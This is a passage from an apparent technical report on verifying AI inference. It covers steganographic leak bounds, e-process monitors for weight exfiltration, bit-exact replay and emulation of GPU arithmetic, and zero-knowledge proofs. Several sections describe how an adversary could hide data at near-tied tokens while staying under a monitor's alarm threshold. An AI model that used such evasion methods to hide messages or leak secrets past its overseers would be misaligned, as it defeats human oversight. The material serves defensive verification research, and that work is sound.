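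The adversary can leak at most r bits per token. Any reply of ℓ tokens that passes has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓr) under honest sampling. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓr) different replies can pass, and choosing among them conveys at most ℓr bits. With r = 0.01 and 500 tokens, at most 32 replies can pass, so the adversary can send at most five bits. The limit holds for any encoding method, and Rinberg and colleagues expect a skilled adversary to get close to it.

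The theorem doesn't establish how low *r* can go before honest replies start to fail. Its bound on false alarms drops below 100% only when *r* exceeds the information in a freely chosen token, about 16 bits, and at that level the warden would accept anything. The researchers therefore had to measure the false-alarm rate.

They also prove a tighter limit for a decoder that cannot learn the seed and an encoder that has no time to search through many possible replies. In their experiments, rounding left more than one possible next token at only about 2% of positions. With two options at each of these positions, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token. An adversary could look for prompts that produce more such positions, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the question of how many more there might be to future work. A further theorem, for an encoder that must commit to each token before it receives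 the randomness for the next, is supposed to give an even tighter limit. But its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same numbers, so it probably contains a mistake.

The number of open positions depends heavily on how the operator runs the model. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, and the replies diverged at about 5% of positions. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own equipment, the replies diverged at 0.2%.

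All of these limits assume that the adversary cannot influence the seeds. An adversary that could would be able to convey information through its choice of seed while every token still matched. Rinberg and colleagues want a trusted generator to tie each seed to its request, with a limit on retries. This matters even more when the prover is the operator, because an operator normally sets its own seeds.

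### The measured reduction

Rinberg and colleagues measured the size of the accepted set by having four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights answer 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their estimate of each token's probability was imperfect, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, the token's rank among the model's raw logits, and sorted tokens into three classes. The table uses a rank limit of eight.

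| Class | Probability score | Rank | Information the adversary might send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Passes | Any | log₂ of the number of tokens that pass |
| Suspicious | Fails | Within the limit | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Fails | Beyond the limit | About 16 bits |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an undetected adversary could send less than 0.5% of the information it could send without the check. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because it is given as below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract but as 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%, in the list of contributions. In 500-token replies, the first figure would mean up to five honest tokens flagged as dangerous per reply, and the second would mean one in every 20 replies.

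Rinberg and colleagues describe the reduction as a slowdown of more than 200 times. They compare against an adversary that sends 16 bits per token by choosing every token freely, which produces gibberish that a much simpler filter would catch. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token. If the adversary already had to hide its message in readable text, at, for instance, 1 bit per token, the slowdown would be about 12 times.

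The accepted set could shrink further if the server followed a fixed rule at near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues suggest choosing the alphabetically first of the nearly tied tokens. The prover then could not justify choosing "morning" over a nearly tied "afternoon".

### Large secrets and small ones

If a model's weights take up 8 × 10¹² bits (one terabyte) and its servers produce 10¹¹ output tokens a day, a thief who controls all of this output and sends *r* bits per token needs 80/*r* days to send out the weights. The table compares the weights with a 10-kilobyte document and a 256-bit encryption key.

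| Bits per token | Weights | Document | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 days | 5,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| 1 | 80 days | 80,000 tokens | 256 tokens |
| 0.08 | 1,000 days | 1 million tokens | 3,200 tokens |
| 0.01 | 8,000 days | 8 million tokens | 25,600 tokens |

At 0.01 bits per token, stealing the weights would take almost 22 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Leaking the document would take about seven seconds of the day's output, and the key would fit into about 50 replies. A cap on the leak rate therefore protects large secrets that lose value over time, but does little to protect a password, a short instruction or the location of a laboratory.

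Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need to steal only the key, which is small. Even without a backup, the thief might not need the full terabyte. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), thieves can compress weights much further than operators do because they can repair the model afterwards, and this could cut the time needed for the theft from months to days.

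### Evidence that accumulates

So far, the warden has judged each reply separately. A patient adversary might leave too little evidence to be caught in any one reply but a good deal across a thousand. However, if the verifier applies a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every reply, an honest prover will almost certainly fail eventually.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a monitor that avoids this. It uses an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the prover's honesty. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether the next reply will contain a suspicious mismatch. Suppose that at most 10% of honest replies do. The monitor might multiply its stake by 2.8 if the next reply contains one and by 0.8 if it doesn't. Against an honest prover, the average multiplier is then at most

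0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the monitor cannot expect to gain. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that such a stake ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the monitor keeps betting. If it does reach 200, the monitor raises the alarm. A prover with suspicious mismatches in 30% of its replies would typically get there after about 35 replies.

The actual design has a 1% risk of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Half of that covers the chance that the monitor underestimated the honest rate. A mismatch alone is too weak a sign of cheating to bet on, because between 41% and 87% of complete honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model. But honest mismatches are concentrated where the two leading tokens are nearly tied, so the monitor keeps seven stakes, each for mismatches with a different minimum gap between those tokens, and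 averages them.

An adversary that couldn't see the seed couldn't tell where the near-ties were, and it triggered the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 replies on all four models. An adversary that knew the seed could limit itself to near-ties, with mixed results. The table gives the highest rate Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested for this adversary and how often the monitor raised the alarm within 250 replies.

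| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Bits hidden per token | Alarm within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The adversary had more room to hide data in the two models with more honest mismatches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 250 replies contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to hide roughly 2,100 bits, or eight encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting leaks to such rates may slow bulk theft sufficiently but doesn't prevent the loss of small secrets.

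The monitor never raised a false alarm in their tests, although all the test streams were reshuffled from the same 250 honest replies. They also tried raising the alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classes would mark as dangerous. This rule flagged at least 98% of the honest streams and missed the adversary that couldn't see the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the scores, so the result counts against alarms based on single tokens but doesn't affect their limit on leakage.

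The 1% guarantee holds only if the honest rate was measured with the same model, software, hardware and mix of prompts. A company can measure it using records from a time when it trusted its server. A verifier that has never trusted the prover would have to generate honest replies on its own equipment, because a cheating prover would benefit from a noisy baseline.

Longer observation should help the verifier further. According to an overview of the field, *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender whose hidden messages change the statistics of the traffic must keep their total length proportional to the square root of the traffic, or face almost certain detection. With 100 times as many replies, the sender could hide only ten times as much. But this "square root law" has exceptions, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cites models in which the hidden messages can grow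 in proportion to the traffic. In AI inference, how much a prover can hide depends largely on how closely it can imitate the pattern of honest rounding errors.

### Whether a small remainder matters between states

A state that runs its own models would use hidden messages to get the results of undeclared work out of a monitored data centre, rather than to steal weights it already has. At 0.01 bits per token, 10¹¹ tokens a day can carry 125 megabytes of hidden data. If a short technical answer compresses to 5,000 bits, this is enough for 200,000 hidden answers a day, compared with 200 million declared replies of 500 tokens each.

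One view is that an agreement can tolerate this. The hidden answers would amount to a thousandth of the declared ones, too few to secretly run a large service for the public or a major research programme. A single set of gradients for a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to send. Rinberg and colleagues, writing about theft from companies, suggest that extremely slow leaks "may be economically irrelevant to either party". The state would also risk detection every day, for a gain it could perhaps get more easily by sending an employee out with a memory card.

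Cankaya is less willing to accept a remaining hidden channel, objecting that statistical checks can limit it but "cannot close it entirely". An operator can combine the three kinds of freedom by using faster software to free chip-time, spending that time on extra batch items, and encoding the results in the choice of outputs to get them past the network taps. Limiting how many bits the channel carries does not limit how much the chips compute in secret. For example, it could take a month of computing to find out whether a design would work, and the answer would fit in a single bit.

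Leakage caps and random sampling are both better suited to slowing AI development than to preventing a few dangerous answers. An agreement to slow development would still need other evidence of how much undeclared work the chips could have done. If an agreement bans particular tasks, the parties have good reason to remove the tolerance by reproducing each checked run exactly.

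## Reproducing an inference run to the last bit

A verifier can do without a tolerance only if repeating an honest computation gives exactly the same digits. Most current inference software can meet this requirement, because its digits vary only with conditions that a prover can record, such as the batch size. AI chips have a reputation for failing it because nobody controls which of their thousands of parallel processing units finishes first, but in most of this software the finishing order doesn't change the digits.

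### Non-determinism and non-invariance

A computation is non-deterministic if its result can change between runs with the same inputs, software and hardware. On an AI chip, the usual cause is atomic addition, in which many processing units add their partial results to one shared total as soon as each is ready. The order of the additions varies, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. A verifier has no practical way to reproduce the order, which according to Cankaya can depend on what is in the chip's fast memory and on whether heat has slowed the chip down.

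A computation is non-invariant if repeated runs agree but the result changes with a condition that mathematically shouldn't matter. Thinking Machines illustrates this with two tests. In one, a chip multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and always gave the same result. In the other, it multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The row's result changed, although each version gives the same result every time it is run.

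This second effect explains most of the variation customers see, because batch size changes with a server's load. A verifier that knows the batch size can recreate the logits, but it could not use any log to recreate the outcome of a race between processing units.

Atomic additions are rare in inference. Thinking Machines finds that a typical forward pass contains none, because programmers have found ways to avoid them with little loss of speed. *RESOLVE* (2026), which presents a tool for testing GPU kernels, reports that only one kernel in a collection of 100 used atomic addition on floating-point numbers.

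### How chips and kernels fix the order of summation

Most of the computation in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The chip's circuits determine the order of addition within the smallest sums, and the software determines the rest of the order.

Nvidia's chips multiply matrices in units called tensor cores, which process small blocks of numbers. Nvidia doesn't fully document how these units round, so Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rules in *Hawkeye* by feeding the cores carefully chosen numbers. In the generation that includes the A100, a tensor core adds eight products to its running total, cuts off the surplus digits, then adds the next eight. In the H100's generation, it adds all 16 at once. Suppose a chip cuts every total to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 6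 and 6. If it adds the sixes one at a time, it cuts 1,006 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds them together, it gets 1,012 and keeps 1,010. No software setting can change the order of addition within a single tensor-core instruction.

Above this level, kernels divide the work among the chip's processing units. A large batch of requests has enough separate sums to keep every unit busy, and each unit can add up its own from beginning to end. A small batch would leave some units idle, so the software may use split-K, which cuts each long sum into parts, computes the parts in parallel and adds the results. Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS, selects between such kernels according to the dimensions of the matrices, one of which grows with the batch.

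The code of cuBLAS is secret, but outsiders can work out where it splits a sum into parts. They choose the inputs so that one product is 1, another is 1,000, a third is −1,000 and the rest are zero. On a chip that keeps only three significant digits, the 1 is lost if it is added to the 1,000, but it survives if the two large numbers cancel in a separate part of the sum. Outsiders can therefore find the boundaries by moving the large pair along the list and checking whether the total is 0 or 1. Yang, Deng and colleagues used this method on a recent Nvidia chip in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) and found, for example, that cuBLAS split certain sums of 576 products into three parts of 192.

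Operations other than addition can also cause differences. The chips compute exponentials and square roots with built-in approximations that vary between generations, and different math libraries can give slightly different sines and cosines. These operations are also repeatable as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

### Repeated runs under fixed conditions

To test whether whole models behave this way, Cankaya ran vLLM and Hugging Face's software on rented Nvidia chips without turning on any settings meant to make results reproducible. The tests used models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, typically with 10,000-token prompts. When the hardware, software, quantization and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs almost always gave identical results. For some models, this was true even with prompts of about 120,000 tokens.

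The exceptions were certain models with integer weights. To multiply with such weights, a chip must first convert them back into floating-point numbers, a step called dequantization. Some dequantization kernels use atomic addition. Cankaya got varying results from a 4-bit version of Qwen 3 8B with one such kernel and identical results with another. Results from Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied for this reason. An agreement could require operators to use repeatable kernels, at least for models that have a suitable one.

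*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found the same pattern in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search. With the widely used PyTorch software, repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed the results on both ordinary processors and GPUs.

Cankaya concludes that a verifier can reproduce a model's numerical output if the prover records five things:

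| What to record | Why it affects the digits | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | The circuits fix the smallest sums and the approximations | When the operator buys new hardware |
| Exact weights, in the quantized form in use | They enter every multiplication | With each version of the model |
| Division of the model among chips, for prefill and for decode | Chips that share a layer each compute part of a sum | Rarely |
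| Software versions and any custom kernels | Kernels fix the order of longer sums | With software updates |
| Batch size in each forward pass | The software chooses kernels by size | Constantly |

Some changes to these conditions don't affect the result. Cankaya got the same digits with one, two or four chips when each chip ran a different set of layers, because the chips only passed finished results to each other. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 made no difference on an A100. But the model's internal values differed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

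Some operators would have to record more. If a server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the log also needs the length and stage of each request. Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can change the numerical results of an unchanged program, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code. If several jobs share one chip, the result may also depend on how much of the chip each job gets, according to *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026). The verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings, since Cankaya's list covers only the numerical part of the computation. Some of this information, such as the custom kernels, may be a trade secret.

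With a complete record, the check is simple. The prover stores a hash of one late set of activations, such as the last layer's values at the last token, and the verifier recomputes the run and compares hashes, with no threshold to set. In the parcel example, the verifier would know whether the prover's chip really ranked "morning" above "afternoon", and the prover could no longer choose between them. A hash does not show how large a mismatch is, so a fingerprint like the random projections of Karvonen and colleagues would be more informative for investigating failed checks.

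### An emulator for ordinary processors

The easiest way to recreate a run is to use the same type of chip, though not necessarily the same card. Cankaya found that A100 cards from two hosting companies gave identical results, and so did H100 and H200 cards, which share their arithmetic circuits. But the A40's results differed from the A100's almost as much as from the H100's, although the A40 and A100 both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. A verifier therefore has to test which chips are interchangeable.

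If the verifier's chip does arithmetic differently from the prover's, the verifier needs a tolerance again. Cankaya's comparison of false declarations showed that the verifier would then notice a different quantization format or attention method, but not a different batch size or a different number of chips sharing the model. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a verifiable inference service that avoids this problem by requiring everyone to use one chip architecture. States may find that harder to arrange, especially if the verifier cannot buy or does not trust the prover's chips.

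Cankaya's solution is an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, or CPU. It recreates each source of rounding:

- Inside the tensor cores, it aligns the products by size, cuts off the digits that the chip would cut off, and adds what remains as whole numbers.
- For exponentials and similar functions, it looks up the chip's own answers, which Cankaya had collected by trying every possible input.
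- For longer sums, it follows the order of the kernel that the chip would use. A catalogue lists which kernel cuBLAS selects for each matrix size.
- It rounds intermediate results wherever the chip would store them in a shorter format.
- It copies the compiler's shortcuts, such as merging a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen 3 4B. With CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source kernel library, the emulator reproduced every value in the feed-forward part on four types of chip. In the more complicated attention part, it matched all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values from a 4,000-token sequence. The detailed attention results are for one layer on an A100, but Cankaya also reports a full pass through all 36 layers with no differences.

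The emulator failed to match cuBLAS in one case, on an H100 with a sequence of 100 tokens. In the last matrix multiplication of the feed-forward part, 37.9% of the values differed. The differences were typically one or two units in the last digit, but an exact check would still fail. They came from a family of secret kernels called nvjet, whose order of summation the emulator did not include. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens and above.

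Cankaya calls this an edge case, which may be too optimistic. The tests ran whole sequences through the model at once, as in prefill. During decode, each request adds only one new token to a pass, so a batch of 64 requests produces matrices with 64 rows, fewer than in the failed test. If cuBLAS uses the same kernels for these, the gap could affect much of the text a model generates.

Yang and colleagues have probably removed the main obstacle. They rebuilt the arithmetic of cuBLAS for the H100 and two newer chips, including nvjet kernels that split long sums. On the H100, 99.82% of comparisons matched to the last bit. The remaining 0.18% involved a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes leaves the last few products out of a sum, so that adding up 8,648 ones, for example, gave 8,640. A verifier would have to reproduce this bug, because it affects an honest prover's results too. The rebuilt kernels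 run on GPUs, so someone would still have to copy their order of summation into the emulator.

Other limits remain:

- Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no new kind of arithmetic in it, but did not emulate it.
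- The tests covered only Nvidia chips. Other researchers have studied the arithmetic of AMD's chips in a similar way.
- Training is outside the emulator's scope, and some common training kernels use atomic addition. DeepSeek avoided it in training its V4 models, so this obstacle is not fundamental.

Cankaya has published the emulator's code, and the paper won a Best Paper award at an ICML 2026 workshop on AI governance, but no independent team appears to have replicated the results as of early October 2026. The components have better support. Thinking Machines and *Signed but Steerable* both found that results were repeatable but depended on batch size. Badash and colleagues independently found that the A100 adds eight products and then eight more, and they reproduced 100,000 small matrix multiplications on a CPU without an error. They left attention and whole models to future work.

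### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Operators don't need to record batch sizes if they use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. The simplest way to make matrix multiplication batch-invariant is to use one kernel configuration for all matrix sizes.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because the model has to sum over all earlier tokens, and a long conversation can leave much of the chip idle unless several units share the work. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer parts on a busy one. Thinking Machines instead fixes the size of the parts, so with a size of 256, the kernel always makes three full parts and one of 232. When the company repeated its Richard Feynman test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

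This consistency makes inference slower. Thinking Machines reported in 2025 that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Cankaya cites this figure as the throughput loss of invariant inference, but it covers only one operation. In a test of a whole server, the time for 1,000 requests rose by 62%, from 26 seconds to 42, though Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimisation. A few days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another open-source inference program.

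DeepSeek claims to have almost eliminated the overhead of bitwise reproducibility in its V4 models of April 2026. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library and avoided split-K wherever it could. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), it also wrote a pair of attention kernels, one of which handles the rounds of work that fill the whole chip. The company reports minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead for decode. Yang and colleagues' results make these self-reported findings plausible. They fixed the order of summation in 27 kernels of another kind and optimised them. Of these, 19 were within 10% of the speed of versions without a fixed order, and some were faster.

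Operators of many common open models can already try this. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting that the developers have tested on Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, among others. The setting switches off some optimisations.

Chu and colleagues use less compute by letting the server run normally and calling a slower, repeatable computation only when the two leading logits are close. Recomputing 18.56% of steps was enough to make whole greedy replies from Llama-3.1-8B independent of batch size, while a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 needed 49.5%. The method makes the text repeatable but not all the activations behind it, so a verifier could not use it to compare hashes of those activations.

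Integer arithmetic would avoid the problem, because integers add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes inference that gives identical results on different hardware. The verifier would not need to reproduce the prover's rounding, but the prover would have to serve customers the integer version of the model.

### What identical digits do not reveal

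With batch-invariant kernels, a verifier cannot detect undeclared requests in a batch from the output. Ordinary kernels can expose a false batch size, but not reliably. In Cankaya's tests, prefill results stopped depending on batch size once the sequence was longer than about 4,000 tokens. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same result, though less often as the text grew longer. The average prompt on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, has about 5,400 tokens. For a prompt of that length, the verifier would probably learn nothing about the batch size from prefill and would have to rely on decode.

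The choice between the two kinds of kernel is therefore closer than it first appears. With invariant kernels, the verifier loses an imperfect signal of hidden batch items. But the record is shorter, one source of honest logging mistakes is gone, and the output no longer depends on a condition that the operator can change from minute to minute.

Exact checks also miss software that runs faster but adds in the same order. Yang and colleagues found that several settings, such as how early a kernel fetches its data, affect only speed. Their fused kernels, which combine a matrix multiplication with the operation after it, performed matrix arithmetic identical to that of cuBLAS. On realistic tasks, they reached 95–168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel. Cankaya therefore claims only that a verifier can detect "numerically relevant" changes to the software.

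Exact recomputation thus removes the choice between acceptable outputs that hidden messages need, but it only partly limits unreported software and unreported batch items.

### What a day of checks would cost

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. In Cankaya's main example, the verifier checks 50 batches of 64 requests with 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The total is

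2 × 10¹¹ × 50 × 64 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Spread over a day, this is 44 trillion operations per second. AMD's EPYC 9965, a large server CPU, can perform at most 27 trillion and sustain perhaps 60% of that, so three would be enough if the work were ordinary arithmetic. The work is about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for OpenRouter's daily traffic of two trillion tokens.

Emulation is slower because the CPU has to imitate each step of the chip's rounding. Cankaya assumes it takes at least ten times as much CPU time, which gives about 30 CPUs. For a more demanding example, with 500 batches and 100,000 tokens per request, Cankaya estimates about 275 CPUs before this overhead. That estimate seems to assume the CPUs run at full speed. At the 60% used for the smaller example, the number is about 460, or 4,600 with a tenfold overhead. Even this is too low for many models,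 because the formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. That part exceeds the rest once the number of tokens reaches about three times the model's width, or about 21,500 tokens for a model that represents each token by 7,168 numbers.

The tenfold overhead is an assumption, and Hawkeye's speed is a reason to treat it with caution. Badash and colleagues needed about 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to reproduce one H100 multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a rate of just under three billion operations per second. At that rate, even the smaller example would occupy almost 16,000 such processors for a day. The comparison is unfair because an M4 Pro is a much smaller processor than a server CPU and the researchers had not optimised their program. They point out that an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once and could also run the emulator on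 GPUs. Still, until someone publishes the speed of an optimised emulator, nobody can say with confidence whether a day's checks would take dozens of CPUs or thousands.

A verifier with matching chips avoids this overhead. But it has to rerun decoding one token at a time in the original batch shape, because a single prefill pass over the finished reply would add the numbers in a different order. Exact replay therefore lacks the main speed advantage of tolerant checks.

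### Fifty batches or 3,200 draws

Because the 3,200 requests in the smaller example come from only 50 batches, the chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records can fall far below Cankaya's 96%. It depends on how the false requests cluster:

| False requests in each affected batch of 64 | Share of batches affected | Chance that 50 batches include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 96% |
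| 4 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 5% |

The bottom row is the most realistic for many violations. All requests in a batch go through the same weights and kernels, so an operator that secretly swaps either one falsifies the whole batch. Hidden messages could appear in only a few customers' replies, which would be closer to the top row.

The verifier could restore the 96% by checking one request from each of 3,200 batches. The other requests in a batch affect a result only through their number, so an emulator can recompute one request on its own, using the summation order for the recorded batch size. The total stays at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, whereas checking the whole batches would take 64 times as much computing, or about 175 CPUs before emulation overhead. The prover has to log the batch size at every step, or about 600 small numbers for a 600-token reply. On a real chip,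 the verifier would have to fill the other 63 places in the batch with dummy requests, so it would lose most of the saving.

Sampling single requests doesn't work with all software. Thinking Machines describes a matrix multiplication method, stream-K, in which a request's position in the batch also changes its result, so the prover would have to record the position too. *Signed but Steerable* tested a form of 8-bit quantization that sets its scale from all the inputs in a batch, and found that the other inputs changed a text's numbers by up to 0.03. With this kind of quantization, the verifier would need the whole batch's data to check a single request.

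## Checking a computation without revealing its contents

Recomputation requires the model's weights, prompts and software, and a prover will refuse to show most of these to a rival. An agreement can also lose its political support in a dispute over what inspectors may see. The verifier therefore needs a way to test a record without seeing its contents.

There are three main proposals. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover runs the computation and sends the verifier a mathematical certificate that the result is correct. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that produces a signed statement about the software running in it. An audit room is a guarded space inside the prover's data centre where computers chosen by each side repeat the computation and release only a verdict.

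| | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE | Audit room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | That the claim holds, and usually the model's architecture | Which software the chip loaded | Pass or fail for each challenged record |
| What the parties must trust | The mathematics and the proving software | The chip's maker and the chip's physical security | Their own computers, simple optical parts and the guards |
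| Cost | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times the original computing time per proof | Little extra computing | A few racks of hardware per site and constant guarding |
| State of development in 2026 | Research software | Commercial products, with difficulties for the largest models | A design on paper |

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

Cankaya gives the general form of the statement. The prover shows that it knows some hidden data *w* for which

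C(x, w) = y

where C is a public computation and x and y are public values. For inference, C is the forward pass, and *w* contains the weights and all the intermediate results. Because the prover has already published a commitment to the weights, the proof shows that this particular model turns x into y. The prompt and reply can stay hidden too, if x and y are only their hashes and the proof also covers the hashing.

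Most of the work in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that most provers for large models check such sums with a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the prover claims that they total 18 instead of 17. The prover has to send a straight line g, where g(0) is the sum of the first half of the list and g(1) is the sum of the second. The correct line is 8 + X, which gives 8 and 9. To match the false total, the prover must send a different line, such as 8 + 2X, which gives 8 and 10.

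The verifier picks a random value, for example X = 5, where the correct line equals 13 and the false one equals 18. The prover must now show that 18 is the sum of a new list half as long, made by extending the original numbers along straight lines: 3 and 2 lead to −2, and 5 and 7 lead to 15. These add up to 13, so the prover's claim is still false. The false claim could go undetected only if the random value fell where the two lines cross, which is a single point among an extremely large number of possible values. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier checks the one remaining number against the prover's commitment. Real systems use slightly more complicated curves and mask the messages so that they reveal nothing about the hidden numbers.

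Exponentials and other functions that are awkward to express as sums need a different method. The prover commits to a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

According to Cankaya, standard systems still reveal the model's number of layers and attention heads because these determine the structure of the equations. A newer method also hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size, but it works for convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

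A valid proof also doesn't show that the hidden model is the one its name suggests. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose weights that make a nominally large model equivalent to a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. An agreement would therefore have to tie each proof to the exact weights that evaluators tested. To show that a hidden conversation was harmless, the prover would also need a second proof, showing that a screening program had classified it as harmless.

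### Arithmetic that a proof can handle

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they cannot directly handle the floating-point numbers that AI chips use. Existing systems first convert the model to fixed-point numbers, and the proof covers this converted model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that running the converted model is a different computation from the one the chip performed.

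They consider the difference acceptable for inference, though not for training. Cankaya reports that a 13-billion-weight Llama model predicts text about as well after conversion, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from 6.520 to 6.528. But a verifier compares individual replies, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the converted model will sometimes produce a different one from the original model. An honest prover could not then prove the reply it actually sent.

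The prover could avoid this by serving customers the fixed-point version. Alternatively, the proof could show only that the reply is within a tolerance, but this would give a dishonest prover back some freedom to alter the reply. The most thorough solution would be to reproduce the chip's rounding inside the proof. Cankaya, whose emulator reproduces the rounding on an ordinary processor, calls doing so inside a proof an open and intricate problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a proof system that would have built-in components for 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point operations and would also keep the architecture private. They designed it for training and expect that a working prototype would take about 36 months and require solving thirteen open problems.

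### The price of a proof

zkLLM, a proof system for language models published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking such proofs takes seconds at most.

Later measurements of zkLLM disagree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of a model of that size and calculated about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. They used a reworked version of the software and a different card, and they don't present the result as a replication. They also found that this version does not tie its proofs to the values of the weights, so a proof still passes if someone changes the weights. The fault is in the code, not the mathematics, but an agreement could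 not rely on such software without a careful audit.

Which current speed counts as the best depends on how much evidence one requires. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained models, reports a time for a 13-billion-weight model that is a sum of separate benchmarks and leaves out some operations. DeepProve proves whole replies, but its published results are for very small models. Xia and colleagues came within about 11% of one of DeepProve's reported speeds. The company Attestable claims by far the fastest speed, in a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

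| System | Model | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama, 13 billion weights | 0.39 | One A100 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion weights | 0.26 | One A100 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 0.69–0.94 | Server CPUs |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 | One H100 |

If Attestable's figure is right, proofs are now about 20 times faster per token than in 2024, for a model more than twice as large. Without that figure, progress at this size looks modest. Some other published speeds are projections. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured complete blocks of very small models and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

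A prover can save much more time by revealing a small part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method in which the prover commits to the entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. The verifier checks these paths in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof contains some of the model's weights and activations, so a rival that requested thousands of proofs a day would collect more and more of them.

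### How sampling makes slow proofs useful

No operator could afford to spend 803 seconds of chip time on every request. But the verifier needs proofs only for the records it draws at random. One GPU can produce about 108 such proofs a day, and Cankaya calculates what this would achieve in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs:

| GPUs making proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs per day | False share ruled out with 95% confidence |
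|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% |

If 100 GPUs made proofs for a day and none failed, this would show that less than 0.028% of inference was false. Even if each proof took 25 minutes, the same GPUs would make about 5,600 a day, enough to rule out a false share above roughly 0.05%.

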